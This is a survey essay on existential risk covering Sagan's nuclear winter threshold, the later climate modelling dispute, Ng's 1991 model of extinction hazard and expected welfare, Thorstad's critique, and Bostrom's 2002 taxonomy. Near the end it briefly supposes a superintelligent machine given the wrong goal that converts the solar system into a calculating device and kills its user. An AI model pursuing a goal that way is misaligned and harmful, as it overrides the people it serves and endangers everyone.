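Sagan's main idea was that the climate effects of nuclear war had a threshold. In the calculations, small amounts of smoke or dust had only minor effects, but beyond a certain amount the effects grew rapidly. He put the threshold at about 100 million tonnes of smoke released almost at once, or "very roughly" 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 between them.

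A first strike against all of one superpower's land-based forces would need at least 2,200 warheads. Sagan concluded that such an attack might be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, because the cold and dark could reach the attacker's own country within days. He hoped that leaders who understood this would be less tempted to strike first.

Sagan considered several ways of living with large arsenals and rejected them. Even on optimistic estimates, missile defences would let through at least 5 to 30 per cent of attacking warheads, which could still be enough to cause the catastrophe. Shelters that could keep families alive for months were too expensive for most people and would not protect countries outside the war. Small, accurate warheads that burrow underground before exploding would start fewer fires, but they would make a first strike more attractive.

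He therefore called for a cut of more than 90 per cent. Below the threshold, he argued, no accident or act of madness could cause a nuclear winter, and the remaining weapons would still deter an attack. The proposal is clever because nobody knows how likely a nuclear war is, and that probability matters much less if the weapons needed for a climatic catastrophe don't exist. Schell, who thought the danger could never fall to zero, had no comparable stopping point short of abolition.

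The threshold is very uncertain. In the 100-megaton case, 1,000 explosions are enough to cause severe cooling, and 1,000 is in the middle of Sagan's range. He recognized this problem and advised governments to assume a value below the low end of the range. He also worried that a country with few weapons might build up to the threshold to be taken seriously as a great power.

Nuclear arsenals have since shrunk a great deal, though not as much as Sagan wanted. The New START treaty, whose term ended in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, according to the National Academies. The combined limit of 3,100 is above the top of Sagan's range, even before counting stored weapons.

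### The dispute over the cooling

Critics first focused on the one-dimensional model, which represented a planet covered entirely by land. Oceans store a great deal of heat, which would warm the air over nearby coasts. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, used a three-dimensional model that included this effect. According to Ossoff's (2016) summary, they expected a "nuclear fall" rather than a winter, with apocalyptic results only in the very worst case.

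Sagan had already answered part of this objection. In 1983 he wrote that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, for example from 40 degrees to 30. In his 1985 talk, which came before Thompson and Schneider's article, he replied to another critic of the one-dimensional model that TTAPS had explicitly said the oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent in the middle of continents and 70 per cent along coasts. He said most estimates of the cooling for a midsummer war were 10 to 25 degrees. The TTAPS team reviewed the subject again in *Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990).

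Sagan made a better point about crops, citing studies of Canadian wheat and barley. These crops would survive a drop of two or three degrees in the growing season with little damage but fail completely if the temperature fell one degree further. A "nuclear fall" could therefore still cause a famine. The correction weakens the case for extinction much more than the case for famine, because Ehrlich and his co-authors had based their warning on long periods of sub-freezing temperatures and near darkness.

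Some scientists thought Sagan had misled the public. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on the blog of the critic Russell Seitz, quotes George Rathjens of MIT, who called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. In 1983, Sagan had thanked Rathjens, among others, for discussing or reviewing his article. The charge is somewhat justified for the phrase "a real danger of the extinction of humanity", but it is less fair to the article as a whole, in which Sagan described the model's limits at length and wrote that "we do not and cannot know that the worst would happen".

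Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, argued that political interests seemed to have influenced some of the models' assumptions as well as the criticisms of them. Officials could accept that the effect might be real and still reject Sagan's conclusion. In a 1985 report to Congress that Scouras and colleagues quote, the US Department of Defense wrote that possible climatic effects only strengthened the need to prevent nuclear war. It insisted that the country must not relax its standards of deterrence in the hope that fear of a nuclear winter would restrain Soviet leaders.

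Research had almost stopped by the end of the Cold War in 1991. It revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In Robock's simulation, 5 million tonnes of soot cooled the world by 1.25 °C on average and reduced rain and snowfall by about 10 per cent. The cooling lasted roughly ten years. The bombs' combined yield was only 1.5 megatons, so if these results are right, a war far below Sagan's threshold could seriously harm the world's climate.

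In 2018, Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, reached a very different conclusion. They simulated the fires, using the amount of fuel in a generic American suburb. Only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, less than a twentieth of what Robock had assumed, and the effect on the climate was too small to distinguish from normal variation. But when they simulated 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly in the stratosphere, they found cooling of up to 2 °C. The two groups disagree much more about how much soot would reach the stratosphere than about what it would do there.

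Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. Whether soot gets that high depends on how much fuel a city contains and whether separate fires merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends up a powerful column of smoke. A suburb may not represent a dense city centre well, but according to a comment on the online post *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, the Los Alamos researchers found firestorms highly unlikely even with a great deal of fuel.

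The National Academies committee, which ran no models of its own, did not settle the dispute in 2025. It judged that researchers understand the climate system relatively well but know much less about how a nuclear war would be fought, how the fires would behave, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. It added that plausible wars today are far smaller than those in the studies of the 1980s. The largest of its four scenarios has 2,000 warheads, compared with 10,400 explosions in the TTAPS baseline. The committee recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results.

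### Famine or extinction

By the mid-1980s, SCOPE's *Food Availability After Nuclear War*, part of a study by an international scientific committee, had concluded that hunger could cause more deaths than anything else after a nuclear war. A more recent online article, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, reports that Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled the world's food supply and argued that famine could kill more people than the war itself. That result assumes that international trade in food stops. Continued trade might save many lives, but a war could also cut off fertilizer and pesticides, which would reduce harvests further.

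Even an extreme famine would probably leave survivors. In his 1985 talk Sagan cited SCOPE's estimates of how many people the Earth could feed. If every country had to live on its own farming, without fuel, fertilizer or other supplies from abroad, there would be food for about a tenth of the population at the time. If people had to live as hunter-gatherers, there would be food for about 50 million. These figures leave out deaths from blast, radiation, cold and disease, so they are not a forecast. Fifty million is about 1 per cent of the 1980s population, the same share that survives in Parfit's example of a war that kills 99 per cent of people.

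Recent authors mostly describe the danger in similar terms. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2023) wrote that cooling by tens of degrees could threaten modern civilization and drive numerous species to extinction. In its summary, the National Academies committee warned of malnutrition, disease, mass displacement and failing supply chains, and the only extinctions it mentioned were local losses of biodiversity. Some writers still connect nuclear winter with the end of humanity, as in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*. But by that article's own figures, smoke would block up to 70 per cent of sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere and 35 per cent in the Southern, so people in the Southern Hemisphere would have a better chance of surviving.

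Human extinction from nuclear winter now looks considerably less likely than Sagan's article suggests, though nobody has ruled it out. The National Academies committee excluded radioactive fallout from its review, for example, so it did not assess the full combination of stresses that worried the biologists in 1983. At the launch of the report, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases. This is sensible advice for anyone planning for a nuclear war, but Sagan's argument depends on the extreme cases.

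Sagan's multiplication is as valid as it was in 1983, because climate science doesn't affect how many people might live in the next ten million years. Even if the probability of extinction fell from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, the expected loss of future people would still be a hundred times the 500 million deaths. But researchers cannot determine from current models whether the true probability is one in ten thousand or one in a billion, since they disagree by a factor of more than 20 about the soot from a single small war.

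In his comparison, Sagan ignored the possibility that a famine with survivors would also prevent most future lives. If 50 million people survived and their descendants never became more numerous, about 5 trillion people would live over the next ten million years instead of 500 trillion. By Sagan's count, that would be 99 per cent as bad as extinction. If the population recovered within a thousand years, the loss would be at most 50 billion lives, or 0.01 per cent of the total. The chance of recovery therefore matters to his argument.

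Sagan's case for smaller arsenals depends much less on this. *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) argues that even a limited war could disrupt the climate and the world's food supply, and that governments should have to account for this in their nuclear strategies. If the paper is right, the risk of famine alone is a strong reason to keep far fewer weapons.

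## Ng (1991): how cautious a long future requires us to be

Sagan assumed that humanity would last another ten million years if it avoided nuclear war, but Yew-Kwang Ng, then at Monash University in Australia, didn't think anyone could count on a particular length of time. In 1991 Ng published a ten-page paper in *Social Choice and Welfare* about decisions that might shorten humanity's life. A society that builds nuclear power stations, for example, gains electricity but may slightly increase the risk that humanity destroys itself. Ng wanted to know when such a gain is worth the risk.

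Ng compared two attitudes. Being *extremely cautious* means refusing anything that lowers our probability of survival, whatever the finite gain. Being *very cautious* means giving survival great weight but still accepting a small enough risk for a large enough gain. An extremely cautious society would have to give up almost every powerful new technology, because almost any of them might have a remote chance of ending humanity.

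Ng argued that the right attitude to extinction risk depends on whether expected welfare is infinite. If it is, even the smallest risk of extinction is infinitely bad, as Schell had argued. But Ng tried to show that it is finite. To keep the problem simple, he treated humanity as a single body that maximizes its expected welfare, and he left animals out. He added up everyone's welfare, as the total view does.

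### A constant hazard

Ng sketched three ways our probability of survival might fall over time. It might fall at a steady rate. It might fall quickly for the next thousand years or so and then level off, once humanity was fairly safe. Or it might stay high until the sun runs out. He found no strong reason to believe either of the last two. Nuclear war threatens us now, but something much more destructive may threaten us in a thousand years, and many other dangers could come before the sun runs out. He chose the steady rate because we know so little, and also because it makes the mathematics much easier.

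Let *r* be the extinction hazard rate. The probability of surviving until time *t* is then e^(−*rt*), and humanity's life expectancy is the area under this curve:

∫ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = 1/*r*, taken from now to infinity

The half-life is the time *x* at which the probability of survival has fallen to one half. Solving e^(−*rx*) = 1/2 gives *x* = ln 2/*r*, or about 0.693/*r*. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, life expectancy is 1,000 years and the half-life is 693 years. Life expectancy is longer because it is an average, and a small chance of surviving for a very long time raises it.

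If humanity faces a constant risk of extinction, *r*, each year, its remaining life expectancy is always 1/*r*, whereas a person's falls with age. Ng guessed that *r* was about 0.01 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of 10,000 years. He offered this as a personal view and didn't derive it from a list of dangers.

To get from survival to welfare, he multiplied the probability of being alive at each moment by the welfare at that moment and added up the results. Let *W*₀ be the world's present welfare per year, *i* the rate at which it grows, and *P*₀ the probability that we exist now, which is 1. Expected welfare is then

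∫ *P*₀*W*₀e^((*i*−*r*)*t*) d*t* = *P*₀*W*₀/(*r* − *i*), if *r* is greater than *i*

If the annual risk of extinction, *r*, is 0.01 per cent and welfare does not grow, expected future welfare equals 10,000 years of welfare at the present level. Welfare growth of 0.005 per cent a year doubles this, and growth of 0.009 per cent raises it to 100,000 years. If welfare grows at least as fast as the probability of survival falls, expected future welfare is infinite.

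When Ng wrote, the world's population was growing by more than 1 per cent a year, and incomes per head were rising too. If that growth continued forever, *i* would be about a hundred times his estimate of *r*, and we would have to be extremely cautious.

### Why growth cannot last

The growth can't continue, because people are made of matter. Ng calculated that a population growing by 1 per cent a year would be about 2.7 × 10⁸⁶ times as large after 20,000 years. Human bodies alone would then need more mass than exists within 20,000 light years of the Earth, which is as far as anyone could have travelled by then. In twice the time, people travelling at the speed of light could reach twice as far and find about eight times as much mass, but the population would have grown by another factor of about 2.7 × 10⁸⁶.

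Slower growth only postpones the problem, because any steady percentage growth eventually outpaces the reachable mass, which grows with the cube of time. If welfare grew only with the cube of time, the integral would be ∫ *t*³e^(−*rt*) d*t* = 6/*r*⁴, which is finite for any constant hazard *r*, however small.

Each person might also become happier. Ng thought that brains like ours limit how much anyone can enjoy, however good their circumstances. He allowed that genetic engineering might one day raise this limit a hundred, a million or even a trillion times, although he expected any attempt in the near future to be disastrous. But he believed that consciousness requires matter organized into something as complex as a brain, and that a brain of a given size can be made only so efficient. Eventually more happiness would require more brain matter, and the limit on mass would apply again.

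This step is speculative, but it requires only that some ceiling exists. Ng also considered someone who thinks that expected welfare will be finite unless we transform ourselves, which could make it infinite. That person should be extremely cautious about everything else but only very cautious about the transformation, because refusing it would give up the infinite future that the caution is meant to protect.

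### A generation that cares somewhat about the future

Ng had another reason to worry about infinite expected welfare. Most of us care about future generations, but less than we care about ourselves. Suppose people now alive would give up one unit of their own welfare if future people gained at least ten. If future people's expected welfare is infinite, any risk to it is an infinite expected loss, and a tenth of an infinite loss is still infinite. These fairly selfish people would have to treat every extinction risk as perfectly impartial people would.

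The present generation might act on its preference by trading its own welfare against the *probability* of destroying the future. It might accept a 0.1 per cent risk in return for a certain gain. Ng showed that this is inconsistent with its other choices. If it took slightly less risk, future people would gain an infinite amount of expected welfare. In return, it could be less generous where there is no extinction risk, for example by demanding that future people gain twenty units for each one it gives up. The present generation could come out ahead, and future people would still be better off, because a finite loss can't cancel an infinite gain. The same kind of improvement could then be made again, without end.

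Ng rejected two ways out. The first is to stop making ordinary sacrifices for the future, on the grounds that infinity plus a finite amount is still infinity. Ng replied that each generation's welfare is finite, so anyone who cares about future people at all should want to help the next three generations if the sacrifice is small. The second is to put present welfare first and use future welfare only to break ties. Ng thought this irrational, because anyone with some concern for the future would accept a tiny loss now for a big enough benefit later. He gave the example of a starving worker who might refuse to trade a bowl of rice for any number of trinkets, but would surely trade a minute fraction of one grain.

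The dilemma disappears if expected welfare is finite. The present generation can then discount a loss to future people to a tenth of its size and weigh the result against its own gains. This may make a finite future more convenient for moral theory, but it is no evidence that the future is finite.

### What very cautious means in numbers

Ng didn't apply his formula to a particular decision. The following arithmetic uses the formula but isn't his.

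If *r* is 0.01 per cent a year and welfare stays constant, the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare. The expected loss from a project with a one-off 0.1 per cent risk of extinction would then be 0.1 per cent of 10,000 years, or ten years of the whole world's present welfare. To make up for this, the project would have to raise everyone's welfare by 10 per cent for a century. Few technologies could do that, though a large enough benefit would justify the risk.

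The standard is much lower for permanent benefits. A project that raised welfare by 1 per cent for as long as humanity lasts would be worth 100 years of present welfare, ten times the expected loss from the risk. The length of the future does not affect the comparison, because it multiplies both the benefit and the loss. A permanent gain of just over 0.1 per cent is enough to justify a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, whether humanity can expect another thousand years or another million. A long future therefore requires great caution about risks taken for temporary gains, but much less about risks taken for permanent ones. This is easy to miss in Ng's paper, which compares finite gains with an infinite loss.

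The second calculation applies a constant risk of extinction to Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people, whose assumptions imply about 50 million births a year. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years, with 50 billion more people born in that time. That is one ten-thousandth of Sagan's figure, but still a hundred times the 500 million deaths he compared it with. At Ng's rate of 0.01 per cent, the number is 500 billion.

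In *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, Ng (2018) quoted Sagan's figure of 500 trillion as an *expected* number of lives, but Sagan had assumed a fixed length for the future. For a constant population of 5 billion to produce an expected 500 trillion lives, the risk of extinction would have to be about 0.00001 per cent a year, a thousand times lower than Ng's 1991 estimate.

### Hazards that fall, rise or are unknown

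Ng's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the hazard is constant. The probability of surviving to a given time is e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of all the hazards up to then. With a constant hazard, *H* grows without limit and the probability of survival goes to zero. If the hazard falls quickly enough, *H* stays finite. Suppose it starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every century. *H* then approaches about 0.144, so humanity has an 87 per cent chance of lasting forever, and expected welfare is infinite even if welfare never grows.

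A much slower fall can have the same effect. Suppose the hazard *t* years from now is 1/(1,000 + *t*) per year, which is 0.1 per cent today and half that in a thousand years. The probability of surviving for *t* years is then 1,000/(1,000 + *t*). Humanity will certainly go extinct at some point and has only an even chance of lasting another thousand years, yet its life expectancy is infinite.

The argument about mass doesn't help here, since it shows only that growth must stop. Ng had a separate argument that humanity will end. The solar system will run out of heat, and if the whole universe is finite, the second law of thermodynamics will eventually make life impossible everywhere. But he admitted that nobody can be sure whether the universe is a closed system, and claimed only that we must accept "the possibility of our mortality". That possibility isn't enough to make expected welfare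 finite, because expected welfare is infinite if there is any chance at all that humanity lasts forever at a constant, positive level of welfare. Ng's answer to whether it is infinite was "an emphatic 'no!'", but his argument supports only the conditional claim that expected welfare is finite if the hazard never falls too far, or if physics guarantees an end.

We may also be unsure what the constant rate is. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that if we find Stern's 0.1 per cent and Ng's 0.01 per cent equally credible, we should discount the far future at a rate close to Ng's. If each rate has an even chance of being the true one, humanity has about an 18 per cent chance of surviving another 10,000 years, nearly all of it from the case in which the lower rate is correct, and a life expectancy of 5,500 years. Averaging the two rates to get 0.055 per cent would understate both figures,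 giving a 0.4 per cent chance of survival and a life expectancy of about 1,800 years.

The hazard might instead rise, as in one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and advanced AI. In that scenario, the hazard increases with the logarithm of consumption, so if consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by the same amount each year. The probability of survival eventually falls too fast for any steady growth in welfare to offset, so expected welfare is finite even without a limit on mass.

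### Why a high risk can make prevention less valuable

In *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that preventing extinction is often less valuable the more likely extinction is, though people usually assume the opposite about catastrophes. He aimed his argument at people who think both that the risk this century is very high, say 20 per cent, and that reducing it has astronomical value.

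His simplest model is like Ng's, but in steps of a century. Each century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. If we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks alone, the benefit is *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving a risk of 20 per cent adds 10 percentage points to our chance of surviving the century, but the future we save is worth only five centuries, because the same risk returns every century. Halving a risk of 2 per cent adds only one percentage point, but the future we save is worth 50 centuries. The benefit is half a century in both cases. Removing this century's risk completely is worth one century.

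Cutting the risk in all future centuries helps more, but less than one might expect if the risk is high. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the formula in *High risk, low reward* implies that a permanent 10 per cent cut in that risk is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90 per cent cut is worth 45 centuries.

Growth in value from one century to the next makes a larger difference. The table gives the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in centuries of present value.

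| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

The last row matches Ng's limit on reachable mass, since it assumes that people settle space in all directions at a constant speed. Thorstad doubts that this will happen, because demographers expect the population to shrink and the expansion would have to start soon. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity has an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries. The benefits in the table grow as the risk falls, so the case for preventing extinction is strongest for people who are fairly optimistic about survival. Ng was one of them, since his estimate of 0.01 per cent a year is about 1 per cent per century.

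### Whether the danger will pass

Someone who thinks the risk is high can avoid this conclusion by arguing that it is temporary. Sagan suggested in a later book that technological civilizations pass through a "time of perils", in which they can destroy themselves and have not yet learned to control that power. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent per century afterwards. *High risk, low reward* puts the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a tenth at 160 centuries, even without growth. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the benefit falls to 3 centuries. If it lasts only two centuries but the later risk is 1 per cent, the benefit is 1.6 centuries.

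Thorstad compares this with a patient who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. Treatment is extremely valuable if the danger will be over after the weekend. But if the danger lasts all year, the patient will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad thinks a short time of perils is possible but that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect one. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and Ord expects it to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's population. If such a country began to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, but the risk would have to fall by much more than a factor of twenty.

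Others hope that settling other planets will make us safe. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 for the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks. An engineered disease could travel to Mars with the settlers. A civilization spread over many light years would be harder to destroy, but we are thousands of years from becoming one.

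Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, additional consumption benefits them less, and they have more to lose if humanity ends. A society that allocated its resources optimally would therefore spend more and more on safety. Under some conditions the risk would fall exponentially towards zero, which would leave humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad objects that in the model, the risk comes from consumption, whereas those who fear extinction mostly blame new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids could be used to direct one towards the Earth. And real governments don't allocate resources optimally, because each would prefer to let the others pay for global safety.

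These are good reasons to doubt any confident prediction of safety, but the case for prevention may not need one. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes dangers we face every year, such as nuclear war, from those we may face only once. Its example is superintelligent AI, which might kill everyone when it is first built but pose much less of a threat if humanity survives that transition. Some suspected dangers may not exist, so surviving ten centuries would not mean having escaped them ten times. The essay suggests a 5 or 10 per cent probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

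When a reader asked why the probability should be 5 per cent rather than 0.5 or 50, the author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement. But even a small probability can have a large effect. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent per century, and a 95 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 8 centuries, some 80 times as much as with a constant risk. If the risk instead falls only to 1 per cent per century, the benefit is less than a fifth of a century. The benefit therefore depends on how low the risk could fall as well as on how likely it is to fall.

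If we also allow some chance that the risk falls to zero for good, the expected value is infinite again. *High risk, low reward* replies that humans may be unable to create infinite value in the finite space they can reach, and that decision theory for infinite values is so unsettled that it may be wise not to base practical conclusions on it. The second reply is more useful here, because an endless future can contain infinite welfare even in a finite space, unless physics brings that future to an end.

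The critics also disagree about population. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argued that common errors make preventing extinction look much more valuable than it is. Mathers (2025), in the online discussion *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, summarized one of Thorstad's objections as being that people have fewer children as countries get richer, so we can't assume that the future population will be as large as resources allow.

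In Ng's formula, a shrinking population can reduce the value of the future more than the hazard *r* does. If *r* is 0.01 per cent a year but total welfare falls by 0.5 per cent a year, the future is worth only 196 years of present welfare instead of 10,000. Ryan Greenblatt replied in the same discussion that low fertility is unlikely to last, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. He added that a very large future population only has to be reasonably possible, which resembles the reply about a temporary danger.

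In 1991 Ng saw no strong reason to expect a dangerous period followed by safety, but he later came to think that the danger is probably concentrated in the near future. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in the interview *Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world*, that most people in the field regard this century and possibly the next as the critical ones. In his Oxford paper of the same year, he wrote that the hazard could stay small if we behave responsibly for a century or two, especially once people live beyond the Earth. A temporary danger makes preventing extinction more valuable, but it also weakens Ng's original reason for using a constant rate.

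### Climate change and two discount rates

Ng applied his model to climate policy in several later papers. Economists usually treat the problem as a choice between our consumption and that of our descendants, and discount future consumption by 3 to 5 per cent a year. Ng accepted these rates for consumption. At 5 per cent, an income of $10,000 a year that starts 201 years from now and never stops is worth $11.56 today. But in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, Ng (2016) argued that we should discount future *welfare* only for the chance that it never happens, at 0.01 per cent a year or less. If climate change could cause extinction, the main benefit of preventing it is that future people will exist, and the higher rate for consumption doesn't apply to that benefit.

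Ng gave an illustration in 2018. If protecting the environment lowers growth in income per head from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent a year, people 300 years from now will be about 65 times as rich as we are instead of 87 times. That is a small sacrifice if the protection makes their existence more likely.

In the 2016 paper, Ng also found that a higher probability of extinction may either increase or decrease our willingness to reduce it. He explained this with the example of a house threatened by fire. As the danger grows, it makes less sense to redecorate, but it may make more sense to clear the vegetation around the house. But if the house will almost certainly burn down anyway, clearing may not be worth the trouble either.

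A small calculation, again not Ng's own, shows both effects. Suppose we face a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year that we can't change, plus a man-made hazard. We can either permanently halve the man-made hazard or raise everyone's welfare by 1 per cent for as long as humanity lasts.

| Man-made hazard per year | Benefit of halving it (years of present welfare) | Benefit of 1% higher welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
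| 0.001% | 433 | 91 |
| 0.01% | 1,667 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 758 | 9 |
| 1% | 97 | 1 |

The benefit of higher welfare always falls as the hazard rises. The benefit of halving the hazard rises at first, because there is more danger to remove, and then falls, because the future we would save gets shorter. Thorstad's result appears in the lower rows. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes a similar point in its subtitle, that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. Even in the lower rows, halving the hazard is worth much more than the lasting 1 per cent gain.

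The problem of infinite stakes also arose in Ng's case for climate policy. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that if a catastrophe could reduce consumption almost to nothing, an extra unit of consumption might become so valuable that we should sacrifice everything we have to prevent the catastrophe. Ng replied that this can't follow if total welfare is finite, because then no catastrophe can cause an infinite loss. He also told Wiblin and Harris that spending all our resources on survival would be self-defeating, since we would die and humanity would end within a generation.

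The case for climate policy also depends on how much extinction risk it removes. Ng accepted that climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction in the near future, but compared the risk to a flight with a 1 per cent chance of a bomb on board, which most passengers would avoid. A much smaller reduction in risk can be enough to justify a policy. Suppose a policy reduces the world's welfare by 1 per cent for a century, a total loss of one year of present welfare. At an extinction hazard of 0.01 per cent a year, the policy makes up for this loss if it lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000.

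In 2018 Ng made a much stronger claim, that the benefits of reducing such risks are many thousands of times the costs under a wide range of assumptions. Ord estimates the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. If all of that were extinction risk and the policy eliminated it, the benefit would be ten years of present welfare, only ten times the cost. A ratio in the thousands would require a far cheaper policy, a much longer future, or descendants far happier than we are. Ng did expect such happiness, from direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres and from genetic engineering.

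## Bostrom (2002): existential risk as a separate class

Ng's model contains only one disaster, the end of humanity. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, placed extinction in a larger class that also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved. Bostrom, then at Yale, presented an early version in April 2001 at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organization concerned with nanotechnology. When he announced the draft online, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he said it paid particular attention to the destructive uses of nanotechnology. This background probably explains some of the paper's priorities, since nanotechnology heads its list of dangers and is its main policy example.

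### The grid and the definition

Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Scope is the size of the group at risk, and intensity is how badly each member would suffer. He set probability aside and combined three levels of scope with two of intensity to get six kinds of risk.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | Theft of your car | Fatal car crash |
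| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable disaster, or at least cope with the damage. A terminal one kills them or cripples them irreversibly, leaving them far less chance of living "the sort of life they aspire to". Bostrom's other examples of global endurable risks include moderate global warming, a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. He stressed that endurable doesn't mean acceptable, and that a disaster humanity survives can still be terminal for the peoples it destroys.

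Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part covers outcomes in which nobody dies. The grid already allowed for these, because he counted a life sentence in prison as terminal for a person and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people. For humanity, the equivalent might be a world government with good enough surveillance to stop technological progress for ever. He compared this to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content.

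Bostrom argued that whether something is a risk depends on what people know at the time. Some of those who built the first atomic bomb worried it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was impossible, but it had some probability given what people knew then, so Bostrom called the first test the first man-made existential risk.

Strictly, then, "existential" describes outcomes. A hazard such as nuclear war has some probability of leading to an existential outcome and some of ending in recovery. Bostrom didn't always use the word this way. He wrote that a war between India and Pakistan is not an existential risk, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. But he also wrote that an all-out nuclear war is an existential risk as long as we can't be sure that it wouldn't exterminate us. By the second standard, the smaller war is also an existential risk if there is any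 chance that it causes a collapse without recovery. A class defined this way needs a minimum probability, which Bostrom didn't give.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes by how they affect humanity's chance of becoming "posthuman". He used the word for a society of people with much greater physical and intellectual capacities than ours and much longer lives. He took the names of the classes partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper".

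A *bang* is a relatively sudden extinction, through an accident or a deliberate act. Bostrom listed eleven, roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to end intelligent life on Earth:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear holocaust
3. we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology
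7. something unforeseen
8. physics disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth
9. naturally occurring disease
10. asteroid or comet impact
11. runaway global warming

In the scenario Bostrom ranked first, someone releases microscopic robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves until they have eaten the biosphere. He ranked it first partly because such robots seemed much easier to build than a worldwide defence against them. In the fourth scenario, people build a machine far more intelligent than themselves and give it the wrong goal. When asked to solve a mathematical problem, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

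He offered the order of his list as a basis for discussion, and writers in the field have since changed their priorities. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critical study of the field, reports that most texts on existential risk now concentrate on engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, a list that omits nanotechnology. Bostrom left supervolcanoes off his list as too unlikely, but Ord later treated them as a possible existential catastrophe.

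In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never become posthuman. Civilization might collapse after people have used up the most easily mined coal, oil and metals, leaving the survivors without the means to rebuild. Parfit's comparison of wars leaves this possibility open. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

In a *shriek*, people reach a posthuman state, but only a very narrow version of what was possible and desirable. Suppose scientists copy a human mind into a computer, and the copy makes itself more and more intelligent. If it stops anyone else from doing the same, the future may reflect the wishes of one selfish person.

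In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization gradually loses the things we value. Bostrom imagined minds that run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly. Those that devote everything to work and copying will multiply faster than the "hobbyists", who spend some of their resources on play or other unproductive activities. After enough competition, no hobbyists may be left. Bostrom thought that preventing this might require a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. But a world government could also cause an existential catastrophe, and he listed misguided and repressive ones among the crunches and shrieks.

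To classify a future as a shriek, one must first decide what is desirable. Bostrom noted that if a good future must include many of the people alive today, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a major existential disaster, because nearly all of us would be dead by then. He did not try to settle whether this person-affecting view is correct. On the total view, an eighty-year delay hardly matters if the future lasts a billion years. People who accept his definition can therefore still disagree about whether a particular future is a success or a disaster.

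### Reasons for a separate category

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom gave four main reasons for treating existential risks as a separate class. Some of these reasons apply equally to large catastrophes from which humanity could recover.

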